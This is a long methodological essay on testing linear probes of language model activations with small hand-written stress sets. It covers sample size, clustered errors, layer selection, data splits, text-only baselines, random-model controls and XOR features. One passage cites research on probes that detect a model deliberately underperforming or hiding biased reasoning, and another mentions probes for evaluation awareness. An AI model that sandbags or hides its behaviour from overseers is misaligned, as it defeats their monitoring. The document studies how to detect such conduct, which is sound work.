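The margin of error is largest when p is 0.5. At that value, a margin of 10 percentage points requires about 96 passages and a margin of 5 points about 384, since halving the margin quadruples the number needed. Writing 384 passages would take between 6 and 19 hours at one to three minutes each, the rate for Gardner and colleagues' contrast sets, and annotators would have to check them all.

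Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes a similar calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions. Under his assumptions, detecting a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time takes 969 questions. Finding out whether one probe is slightly better than another would take roughly as many independent passages.

Small experiments are also more likely to produce extreme results by chance. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) surveyed experiments from a 2019 language-processing conference in which people rated the output of systems, and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. In the smallest samples, the reported differences between systems varied more and tended to be slightly larger. The paper notes that such a trend can indicate publication bias, because a small study with a dull result is more likely to go unpublished. Similarly, if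 20 teams each wrote a stress set of a dozen passages and only the teams whose probes failed reported their results, readers would overestimate how often probes fail.

### Passages that share a template

All the calculations so far assume that an error on one passage doesn't make an error on another more likely. Passages from the same template break this assumption, because whatever confuses the probe in one of them is probably in the others too. The standard correction divides the number of passages by the "design effect":

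effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of passages per template, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two passages from the same template. Suppose the team wrote its 12 independent passages from three templates, four from each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the 12 passages provide about as much information as 4.8 unrelated ones. Using 4.8 in the Wilson formula widens the interval to roughly 27% to 92%. The wider interval still excludes 10%, but by less. If all 12 passages came from one template, they would provide less information than two unrelated passages.

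The right value of ρ depends on what the items share. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated it at about 0.74 for a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school problems that come in many versions with different names and numbers. At that correlation, the 12 passages would be worth only 3.7 independent ones. For programming tasks from the same software project, ρ was typically about 0.03, which would make the passages worth 10.9. Passages that differ only in names are probably more like the school problems.

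Qiu also measured this effect by repeatedly drawing 100 school problems. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, stayed about the same width and contained the right score only 51% of the time.

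A common remedy is the clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for questions that come in groups. It adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on question i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If the probe tends to get whole groups right or wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error bar grows. On DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each of 588 texts, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can do the calculation.

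Clustered intervals don't work well with only a few groups. In the simulations of Bowyer and colleagues, those based on the central limit theorem were too narrow on small datasets. The only method with the right coverage was a Bayesian one that models how much difficulty varies between groups. Qiu resampled whole groups, and the intervals contained the right score 85% of the time with ten templates. When all 40 programming tasks in a draw came from one project, the intervals never contained the right score, because a single project provides no information about how projects differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from results outside the evaluation, either other systems' earlier results on the same tasks or a pilot run on other questions. A team with a new stress set usually has neither, so it should write each pair with a different structure.

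Running the same passages again doesn't increase the number of independent passages either. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had a language model write the second line of a rhyming couplet. They replaced one of its activations with the activation from a couplet with a different rhyme, and counted how often the new line switched to that rhyme. With five pairs of prompts and 20 samples per pair, the line switched 63% of the time at the best layer. Treating the 100 samples as independent would give an interval of about 54% to 72%. Ma and Rui resampled whole pairs instead and got 48% to 78%, which may still be too narrow with only five pairs.

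### Choosing the worst layer or the best moment to stop

Suppose the team trained a separate probe on each of the model's 32 layers and reported only the one with the most errors. Even if every probe had a true error rate of 10%, the worst of the 32 would usually show a higher rate in the test. If the probes made errors independently, there would be a 56% chance that at least one made four or more errors on 12 sentences, compared with 2.6% for a single probe chosen in advance. Probes on neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, so the real chance is probably lower than 56%.

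The Bonferroni correction multiplies the probability for one probe by the number of probes. This gives an upper limit on the probability that at least one probe produces such a result by chance, however similar the layers are. For eight or more errors at a true rate of 10%, the limit is 32 × 0.0000034, or about 1 in 9,000, so choosing the worst layer is very unlikely to explain the invented result. For the sign test, 32 × 0.073 is more than 1, so 9 correct pairs out of 12 would be no evidence if the team had picked the layer with the best ranking.

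Picking the best layer can make a probe look accurate when it is only guessing. A guessing probe gets at least 10 of 12 passages right 1.9% of the time. With 32 such probes, the chance that at least one does this well can be as high as 46%.

In a separate part of their study, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyming word and tested them on 200 held-out couplets. For each model, they picked the layer with the largest gap in accuracy between two positions and gave a 95% interval for that gap. The interval doesn't account for their having picked the largest gap. It was probably also too wide, because they hadn't stored the results for each couplet and so couldn't make a paired comparison of the two positions. It is hard to tell which effect is larger.

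Choosing the layer on other data avoids the problem. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that contain the same alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process. He divided the requests into eight groups, keeping each harmless type with its harmful counterpart. When testing on one group, he chose the layer using only the other seven.

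Adding passages until the probe fails is a subtler form of selection. Suppose a probe's true error rate is 10%, and the team plans to test it on 24 independent passages. Six or more errors would be significant at the 0.05 level, and this happens 2.8% of the time. If the team instead checks after every passage and stops as soon as the errors so far are significant, the chance of a false alarm within 24 passages rises to about 9.5%. It continues to rise if the team adds more passages.

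Discarding passages that the probe gets right would be even worse. A probe with an error rate of 10% makes eight errors on average on 80 independent passages. A team could report those eight errors along with only four passages that the probe got right, and get the same result as the invented example, eight errors in 12 passages. The probability of 3 in a million is valid only if the team chose the 12 passages before running the probe.

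### Splitting a small collection

If a team has only 24 labelled passages and uses some to adjust the probe and the rest to test it, the choice of which passages go in each group can distort the result.

In one example, discussed online, a researcher shuffled the parameters of LLaMA-2-13B, which should have destroyed most of what the model had learned, and then trained truth probes on its activations. The data were 1,500 statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, with 80% used for training and 20% for testing. Some accuracies were well below 50%, and a reader asked how this was possible, since a probe that learned nothing useful should perform at chance.

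The likely explanation was that the collection was balanced. Suppose it contains ten statements about India, five true and five false. If a random split puts all five true statements and three false ones in the training data, the two left for testing are both false. A probe that learns to associate "India" with truth gets both wrong.

With eight statements for training and two for testing, the two test statements have the same label in 4 out of 9 splits. The training data then contain more of the opposite label, so a probe that follows the majority gets both test statements wrong. In the other 5 out of 9 splits, the training data are evenly balanced, and a probe that gives both test statements the same answer gets one right. The average accuracy is 5/9 × 1/2, or about 28%, even though the word "India" has no connection with truth in the full collection.

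Leave-one-out cross-validation on a stress set means training a probe on 23 of the 24 passages, testing it on the remaining one, and repeating this for each passage. When an independent passage is left out, the training data contain 12 dependent passages and 11 independent ones, so a probe that always outputs the more common training label would wrongly label the test passage "dependent". The counts are reversed when a dependent passage is left out, so this probe would be wrong all 24 times. Leaving out a whole pair at a time avoids this by keeping the training labels balanced.

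The reader suggested drawing the training and test items separately from the full collection, with replacement, so that neither draw affects the other. The same item could then appear in both sets, which would make the test easier. The researcher reran the probes on 10,000 generated passages to check that the very low accuracies don't occur with more data.

Related items on both sides of a split can also make a test too easy. Qiu first split the school problems by template within each difficulty level, then found that most of the original questions used to write problems in the first part had also been used for problems in the second, at another level. Splitting by original question instead barely changed the main result, but it made a correction to the intervals look less successful for a different score, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

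Repeatedly splitting a small collection doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from its size. Tsatsos averaged over eight tests, but any two shared six of their seven training groups, so their results tended to be correlated. He therefore calls his intervals "nominal" and relies more on agreement across four model families and on a separate collection of 2,474 requests. Using a stress set only for testing avoids most of these problems.

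### A set that nobody drew at random

An interval from 35% to 90% has to describe the error rate on some population of passages. The writer made up the 12 passages and deliberately filled them with misleading features, rather than drawing them at random from all independent passages, so the interval can't be assumed to apply to independent passages in general.

Psychologists have argued about a similar problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells a thought experiment that Clark took from Coleman. One experimenter picks some nouns and some verbs at random, tests people on them, and finds a significantly higher average for the nouns. Another picks different nouns and verbs and finds a significantly higher average for the verbs. Both may be right about the words they tested, but they are wrong to generalise to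 all nouns and verbs, because their calculations allow for differences between people but not between words.

This mistake can be serious. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind and found that, in extreme cases, tests that allow for only one source of variation produced false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. A team would make the same mistake if it trained ten versions of the probe, ran them all on the 12 passages, and treated the 120 outputs as if they came from 120 independent passages. Training more versions would show whether the result depends on one training run, but it wouldn't increase the number of passages.

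Researchers now often use mixed-effects models, which estimate separately how much results vary between items. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) recommends them in a re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic. But 12 passages are too few to estimate that variation well, and a better statistical model doesn't turn a chosen set into a random sample. In a post on the blog *Technology and Language*, Grieve-Smith gives the general rule that statistical significance requires a representative sample.

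Miller avoids this problem by assuming that an evaluation's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". For a stress set, the most defensible super-population is the passages that the same writer would produce by the same procedure. The interval then describes how much the result might change if the writer made another dozen. It doesn't cover passages by other writers or independent passages in ordinary text.

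Matching items across conditions reduces part of the problem. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that researchers had misunderstood Clark's critique. According to a summary by Schuurman (2011), the bias Clark described arises when experimenters pick the items for each condition separately and at random. If they match the items instead, differences between items largely cancel out. The pairs in a stress set are matched, which makes the comparison of dependent and independent passages fairer but doesn't make the pairs typical of other text.

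A chosen set can still refute a general claim. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", even if the person who found it went to Australia to look for one. Suppose a team claims that its probe detects dependence in any short English passage about everyday events, with an error rate of about 10% whatever the topic or wording. Eight errors in 12 clear passages of that kind then count heavily against the claim, even if the writer deliberately looked for difficult passages, because the claim covers those too.

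The stress set result would not refute the claim that the probe errs on 10% of independent items in the corpus on average. Suppose one in 50 of those items resembles the stress set. If the probe errs on 67% of these and on 8.8% of the rest, its average error rate is still 10%. To find out how common such items are, the team would have to count them in a random sample of the corpus.

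## Working out why the probe failed or passed

The invented probe's eight errors show that it is unreliable on passages like the 12 independent ones. The team's next step depends on the cause. If the cut-off is wrong, the team can move it in a few minutes, but if the probe has learned to detect shared topics, no cut-off will help. The table lists six explanations, what each predicts for the matched passages, and a follow-up that helps distinguish it from the others.

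| Explanation | Prediction for the matched passages | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned a shortcut | The same label for both passages if both contain the shortcut, and the wrong ranking if only the independent one does | Group the pairs by the shortcut they reverse, and run a text-only baseline |
| Threshold shift | Too many "dependent" outputs for both kinds of passage, but nearly all pairs in the right order | Choose a new cut-off on fresh passages and test it on others |
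| The passages are unlike the training data | Errors on easy passages in the same style too | Build the same contrasts into edited corpus passages |
| The labels are wrong | Errors mostly on passages that careful readers dispute | Have new annotators label all 24 passages |
| The language model itself links the words | Errors mostly where changing the first word changes the model's prediction for the second | Measure that change for all 24 passages |
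| The model has the information, but not in linear form | Poor ranking by a linear probe and better ranking by a more flexible one | Train a bilinear probe or a small network on the same corpus |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Wrong labels are the least likely if annotators have already checked the passages. From the probe's held-out error rate, we would expect about one error in 12 passages, so wrong labels would have to account for about seven more, and every annotator would have to have missed a hidden link in each of those passages. More plausibly, the people who labelled the corpus had a broader idea of dependence.

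### From an error rate to a cause

A likelihood ratio compares how probable the same result is under two hypotheses. If the probe errs on 70% of passages like these, the probability of exactly eight errors in 12 is 23%. If it errs on 10%, the probability is about 3 in a million. The number of ways to choose the eight passages is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves

(0.7 / 0.1)^8 × (0.3 / 0.9)^4 = 7^8 / 3^4 ≈ 71,000

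Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. A team that had considered an error rate of 10% a thousand times more likely than one of 70% should now consider 70% about 71 times more likely. The exact alternative matters little, since using 50% instead of 70% would still give a ratio of 37,000.

The ratio of 71,000 to 1 compares two error rates, and a shortcut is only one possible cause of the higher one, so the ratio doesn't give the odds in favour of a shortcut. Suppose that the probe's scores on held-out items are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1.28 for dependent items and −1.28 for independent ones. With a cut-off at zero, the probe errs on 10% of each class. Suppose also that every short, hand-written passage scores 1.8 higher than a similar corpus item would. About 70% of independent passages then score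 above zero. Eight errors are as probable under this shift as under a shortcut that misleads the probe 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is 1 and the errors don't favour either.

Comparing the scores within each pair can distinguish these explanations, because adding 1.8 to every score doesn't change which passage scores higher. With these bell curves, the probe would still rank about 96.5% of pairs correctly, which means 11 or 12 out of 12 in most tests. A probe that responded only to features that both passages share would rank about half correctly, and fewer if the shortcut occurred only in the independent passages.

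The probe ranked 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, which is between the two predictions and doesn't settle whether the threshold shifted. If the probe ranked pairs at random, it would get nine or more right 7% of the time. If it ranked 96.5% correctly, it would get nine or fewer right less than 1% of the time. That would be strong evidence against a threshold shift if the 96.5% applied to these pairs, but it comes from corpus items, and the team wrote its pairs to be difficult. A probe that ranks 85% of such pairs correctly would get nine or fewer right 26% of the time.

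The labels hint that both problems may be present. If 11 of 12 dependent passages score above zero, the centre of their bell curve is at about 1.38, close to where it was. The centre for independent passages, with 8 of 12 above zero, has risen from −1.28 to about 0.43. The distance between the centres has therefore shrunk from 2.56 to 0.95. Tsatsos uses the standard formula that connects this distance to ranking,

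probability of correct ranking = Φ(distance / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A distance of 0.95 gives 75%, which happens to match 9 out of 12. A uniform shift would have raised the dependent passages' scores too. However, the estimate for the dependent passages depends on a single error, so this is only a hint. Writing two dozen more pairs would be better than analysing these 12 further.

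Large threshold shifts occur in practice. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on the XSTest collection and set its threshold to catch 90% of the harmful requests there. On another collection, OR-Bench, the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34%. The probes also ranked requests less accurately, and AUROC (here on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.88–0.93 to 0.67–0.84. A better threshold would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

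The team in the invented example can check for a shift by choosing a new cut-off on a dozen fresh pairs and testing it on another dozen. If errors in both classes fall to around 10%, the cut-off was the problem. If the team instead chose the new cut-off on the original 24 passages and reported accuracy on those same passages, the probe would look better than it is.

### Unfamiliar passages and non-linear information

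If the probe fails only because the passages are unlike the corpus, it should also fail on easy passages in the same style. To check this, the team can write a dozen independent passages with no shared topic, repeated words or misleading connectives. If the probe gets these right, unfamiliar style alone probably doesn't explain its errors on the harder passages.

At their default cut-off, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench requests that sound harmful but aren't, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions from another collection. The comparison is rough, but both kinds of request are harmless and neither was in the training data, so the alarming content probably caused most of the difference.

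A fuller design varies the style and the property separately. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that supposedly detect whether a language model represents a prompt as part of a test. Test prompts tend to have a characteristic format, so the paper uses a 2×2 set of prompts that partly separates format from context. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise to free-form prompts. In the running example, the four groups would be dependent and independent passages, each written in both the hand-written style and the style of the corpus. Errors only in the hand-written style would suggest that the probe failed because the style was unfamiliar. If errors followed a reversed shortcut in both styles, the shortcut would be the better explanation.

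A linear probe can also fail because the relevant information isn't in linear form. For example, in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) trained small BERT-like models on artificial sentences, then trained probes to estimate the probability that a stretch of words formed a grammatical unit. Each probe used the activations at the first and last words of the stretch, joined end to end, so a linear probe could only add separate contributions from the two words.

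For ten-word stretches of real English, the linear probe's estimates correlated at 0.51 with the correct values. A small network with 16 hidden units, used as a probe, reached 0.77. The two probes did about equally well on the vectors from before the model's first layer. The small network's advantage therefore came from information that the model's layers had added, which the linear probe could only partly recover.

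If a bilinear probe or a small network passes the invented team's stress set, the activations probably contain information about dependence. But a more flexible probe can learn more of the task by itself, so it needs controls.

### Classifiers without activations

The easiest control to run is a text-only baseline trained on the same corpus, with features such as the words in the passage and the distance between the marked words. If the baseline also has a held-out error rate of about 10%, the probe's held-out score is no evidence that the activations contain more than those features. If the baseline mislabels the same eight independent passages as the probe, the probe has probably learned something similar to what the baseline learned.

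Tsatsos tried several text-only classifiers. The best one used sequences of three to five characters. It had an AUROC of 0.73 on XSTest, where the probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20, and 0.64 on OR-Bench, where they beat it by 0.03 to 0.20. The probes' lead therefore varies with the collection, and a lead on the corpus may not carry over to the stress set. A probe could also beat the classifier by using a better shortcut, since character sequences are a crude way to detect something like a shared topic.

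Another control is to remove the text that reveals the answer. In *The Illusion of Intent*, removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious requests from 1.0 to below 0.10. This is clear evidence that the probes relied on those words, but the size of the drop exaggerates how much. A probe with no useful information should score around 0.5, whereas a score below 0.10 means that it ranked nearly every pair of malicious and harmless requests backwards. The remaining text must have contained cues that pointed the wrong way.

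*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* avoids part of this problem by also training models to show a behaviour without mentioning it in their output. Probes for deliberate underperformance had an AUROC of 0.51 on these models, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text. Probes for biased answers had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.74. These comparisons change the model as well as the text, and the extra training could have affected the activations. Still, filtering the text also lowered the AUROC for both behaviours.

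The invented team could delete "because" from the independent passages that contain it. A large drop in the score would show that the probe responds to the word. The team should also delete the word from some dependent passages, in case the probe is only responding to ungrammatical sentences.

### Random labels and random models

Another control is to use random labels, as Hewitt and Liang did. They defined a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random labels. Their linear probe had a selectivity of 26 points.

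Zhao and colleagues used this control to compare their two kinds of probe on a different task, predicting the structure of a sentence. At the ninth layer, the small network was slightly more accurate than the linear probe (81.0% against 80.1%), but it also got 69.3% of random labels right, compared with 59.5% for the linear probe. Its selectivity was therefore much lower, and more of its accuracy could have come from memorising.

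In the running example, the team would give each pair of words a random label and use it wherever the pair occurs. If the probe failed to learn these labels, that would suggest it can't memorise many pairs. The probe could still be using a shortcut such as the distance between the two words, because distance doesn't help predict random labels. A probe that relied entirely on distance could therefore have excellent selectivity.

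*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a stronger control, which is to run the whole analysis on copies of the language model with random parameters. Such a copy can't have learned anything, so whatever a probe finds in it must come from the input text and the model's design. The paper's title refers to a similar check from 2009, when researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparently significant responses to the emotions in the pictures because they had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number.

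The paper compares trained models with 100 random copies in three experiments. In the first, probes used BERT's activations, averaged over the text, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but their results weren't distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer. A random network still produces different activations for different words, so a probe can learn that words like "awful" go with negative reviews. However, the trained model's advantage grew in later layers, and with only 1,000 sentences the experiment may have missed a real difference.

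In the second experiment, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. According to the paper, this doesn't mean that the other layers contain no information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the initial word vectors and survives passing through random layers.

The third experiment used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word vectors from before the first layer already explained about 45% of the variation in location. After random layers, this fell to about 38%. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had added some geographical information. Comparing them only with guessing would have made it look as if they had added all of it.

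The copies in the third experiment kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above. The invented team should do the same, because it wants to know what those layers compute about two words. It should then train probes on the copies and test them on the corpus and the stress set. If these probes also get about 90% of held-out items right, the corpus task doesn't require a trained model. If they also rank about 9 of the 12 pairs correctly, the original probe's ranking isn't evidence that training taught the model anything about dependence.

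### Could the neighbouring words be enough?

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, argue that no such baseline can determine what a model represents. Their "context-only hypothesis" is that the probe uses an activation only as a record of the neighbouring words and learns the rest of the task itself.

To see whether this was possible, they trained classifiers to identify a word's neighbours from its BERT activation alone. At the best layers, the classifiers correctly predicted the next word 62% of the time and the previous word 51% of the time, out of more than 8,000 possible words. Accuracy was 24% for words two places away and 15% for words three places away. Before the first layer, it was about 12% or lower at every distance. The classifiers had a hidden layer, so a linear one might do worse, but the activations contain a lot of information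 about nearby words.

Kunz and Kuhlmann then argue that the usual baselines don't exclude the hypothesis. Information about neighbours can't help with random labels, so a probe would score poorly on those even if the hypothesis were true. Word vectors from before the first layer contain little information about neighbours, so a probe can be expected to do better with activations that contain more. Random models do mix in information about neighbours, but a trained model may preserve that information better.

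They also question the idea that a simple or lightly trained probe must be finding something already there. With up to 512 training examples, the probe did better on the initial word vectors than on layer 6 of BERT, and layer 6 did better only with more. If layer 6 represented grammatical links directly, its advantage should have been greatest when the probe had few examples.

The objection is sound for these baselines. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence against the hypothesis itself. They trained models on sentences that a program generated from grammatical rules. These sentences contained none of the cues from meaning that concerned Hall Maudslay and Cotterell. Linear probes still recovered sentence structure with a score of about 71 out of 100, compared with less than 41 before the first layer. Zhao and colleagues also prove that computing the probabilities of grammatical units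 is an optimal way to fill in missing words in such text, so learning to do this would have helped the models in training. But nearby words reveal a lot about grammar even in artificial sentences, so these results don't rule out the context-only hypothesis either.

For a linear probe, we can test the hypothesis more directly with passages whose answer depends on a combination of words. Here is an invented one:

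"Lena tossed a coin in the morning and again in the evening. Anna saw the *morning* toss land heads. Ben saw the *morning* toss land heads."

The words in italics vary, and the marked words for the probe are the two occurrences of "heads". Replacing one or both occurrences of "morning" with "evening" gives four passages, including the original. The results are dependent if Anna and Ben saw the same toss, and independent otherwise. In both classes, "morning" and "evening" occur equally often in each position. If an activation contained only a fixed contribution from each preceding word, a linear probe would misclassify at least one of the four passages, for the same reason it failed on the keys and corks.

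A linear probe that classifies all four passages correctly across many such sets must be using some combination that the model has computed. That combination might be trivial, though, because the dependent passages repeat a time of day and the independent ones don't. Varying the wording, for example by writing "before lunch" for one of the mornings, would make repetition less useful to the probe.

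### The exclusive-or argument

The exclusive-or of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. In the four passages, the features are "Anna saw the morning toss" and "Ben saw the morning toss", and the results are independent when the exclusive-or of these features is true. A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from separate representations of the two features, so one might expect a probe to find it only where it is useful for the model's computation.

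In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could detect exclusive-ors that seem to have no use, such as one combining whether a text contained "true" or "false" with whether it contained "banana" or "shed". If this holds for arbitrary features, it is hard to explain why linear probes ever work on new kinds of data.

To see why, let a be 1 for dependent passages and −1 for independent ones, and let b be 1 for passages from the corpus and −1 for hand-written ones. The product ab then plays the role of the exclusive-or, since its value depends only on whether a and b match. In the corpus, b is always 1, so ab equals a and training can't distinguish them. If the activations represent both equally strongly, the probe will give them equal weight:

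score = a + ab

The score is 2a in the corpus. For hand-written passages, b is −1, so the score is a − a, or zero. The probe could no longer separate the classes, because of a feature unrelated to dependence. The same would happen with any other feature that was constant in training and then changed.

Probes often do better than this. Tsatsos's probes, for example, did worse on OR-Bench but stayed well above chance. Readers of Marks's post suggested several explanations.

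The most convincing explanation is that models represent exclusive-ors more weakly than the original features. If the exclusive-or ab has strength s relative to a, a typical probe gives it a weight proportional to s, so ab contributes s² to the score. The gap between the classes is then proportional to 1 + s² in the corpus and 1 − s² on hand-written passages. If every exclusive-or has s = 0.3, the gap shrinks by only about 17% when one constant feature changes, but by about 95% when ten change at once. This could explain why probes still work after small shifts and sometimes fail badly after larger ones.

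Another reply is that exclusive-ors arise by accident. If a model computes one feature slightly differently when the other is present, that difference may be enough for a probe to detect the exclusive-or. This can happen even in networks with random weights. The team should therefore also run the four coin passages on models with random weights, because if the probe succeeds there, combining the words took no training.

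It is also unclear how general the finding is. One reader tried a different model and got over 90% accuracy on each of two features, but no more than 75% on their exclusive-or. A linear probe can reach 75% without detecting the exclusive-or if it detects whether at least one feature is true, because the two match in three of the four combinations.

The strongest form of the claim is mathematically limited, because representing the exclusive-or of every subset of n features requires at least about 2^(n/2) dimensions. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, enough for at most 24 features. However, the argument about probes depends only on exclusive-ors of two features, so this limit doesn't remove the problem.

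Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did poorly on negated statements. This fits the argument about exclusive-ors, because truth is the same as the exclusive-or of truth and negation in statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those statements could learn either one. But a probe that mostly ignored "not" would make the same errors, so the result doesn't show that exclusive-ors were responsible.

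By this argument, the invented probe could fail on unfamiliar passages even if the corpus contains none of the shortcuts on the team's list. The remedy is to add hand-written passages of both classes, separate from the stress set, to the training data so that b varies and training can distinguish a from ab. Marks considered the problem more serious than an ordinary shortcut because it isn't possible to vary every feature this way.

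### After a pass

If the probe had instead labelled all 24 passages correctly, that would be evidence that it doesn't rely on the shortcuts that the pairs reverse. It could still rely on a shortcut the writer didn't think of, for example if the writer tended to place independent events in different countries.

Running the controls on the stress set can reveal some of these. If the text-only baseline or the probes on random models also pass, the passages probably contain a give-away and the team should rewrite them. Running the controls is a good idea even when the probe fails, since a give-away may have helped it with some pairs.

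A pass also doesn't show whether the language model uses the information. The team could test this by shifting the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the model's output changes. In a left-to-right model, the activation at the second marked word comes too late to affect the prediction of that word, so the team could add a question after the passage, such as "If Anna's side had been tails, what would Ben's have been?", and measure how the shift changes the answer.

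If the answer changes as expected, and shifts in random directions don't have the same effect, the model probably uses the information. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still use the information, because language models have backups that can produce the same answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a system that copies its input to two places and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. When the input is 1, setting one copy to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other copy is still 1.

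### Writing up the result

The invented team could report its result like this:

> To test a linear probe for dependence, we used 12 independent passages and 12 matched dependent ones, after annotators had confirmed the labels. The probe classified 8 of the 12 independent passages and 11 of the 12 dependent ones as dependent, although its error rate on held-out items is only 10% in each class. Its error rate on independent passages like these is therefore almost certainly well above 10%. It gave the dependent passage the higher score in 9 of the 12 pairs, but 12 pairs are too few to tell whether it relies on a shortcut, has the wrong cut-off for these passages, or both. We plan to write 24 more pairs and to run a text-only baseline and probes on randomised models. Until then, we do not claim that the probe detects dependence, or that the language model fails to represent it.
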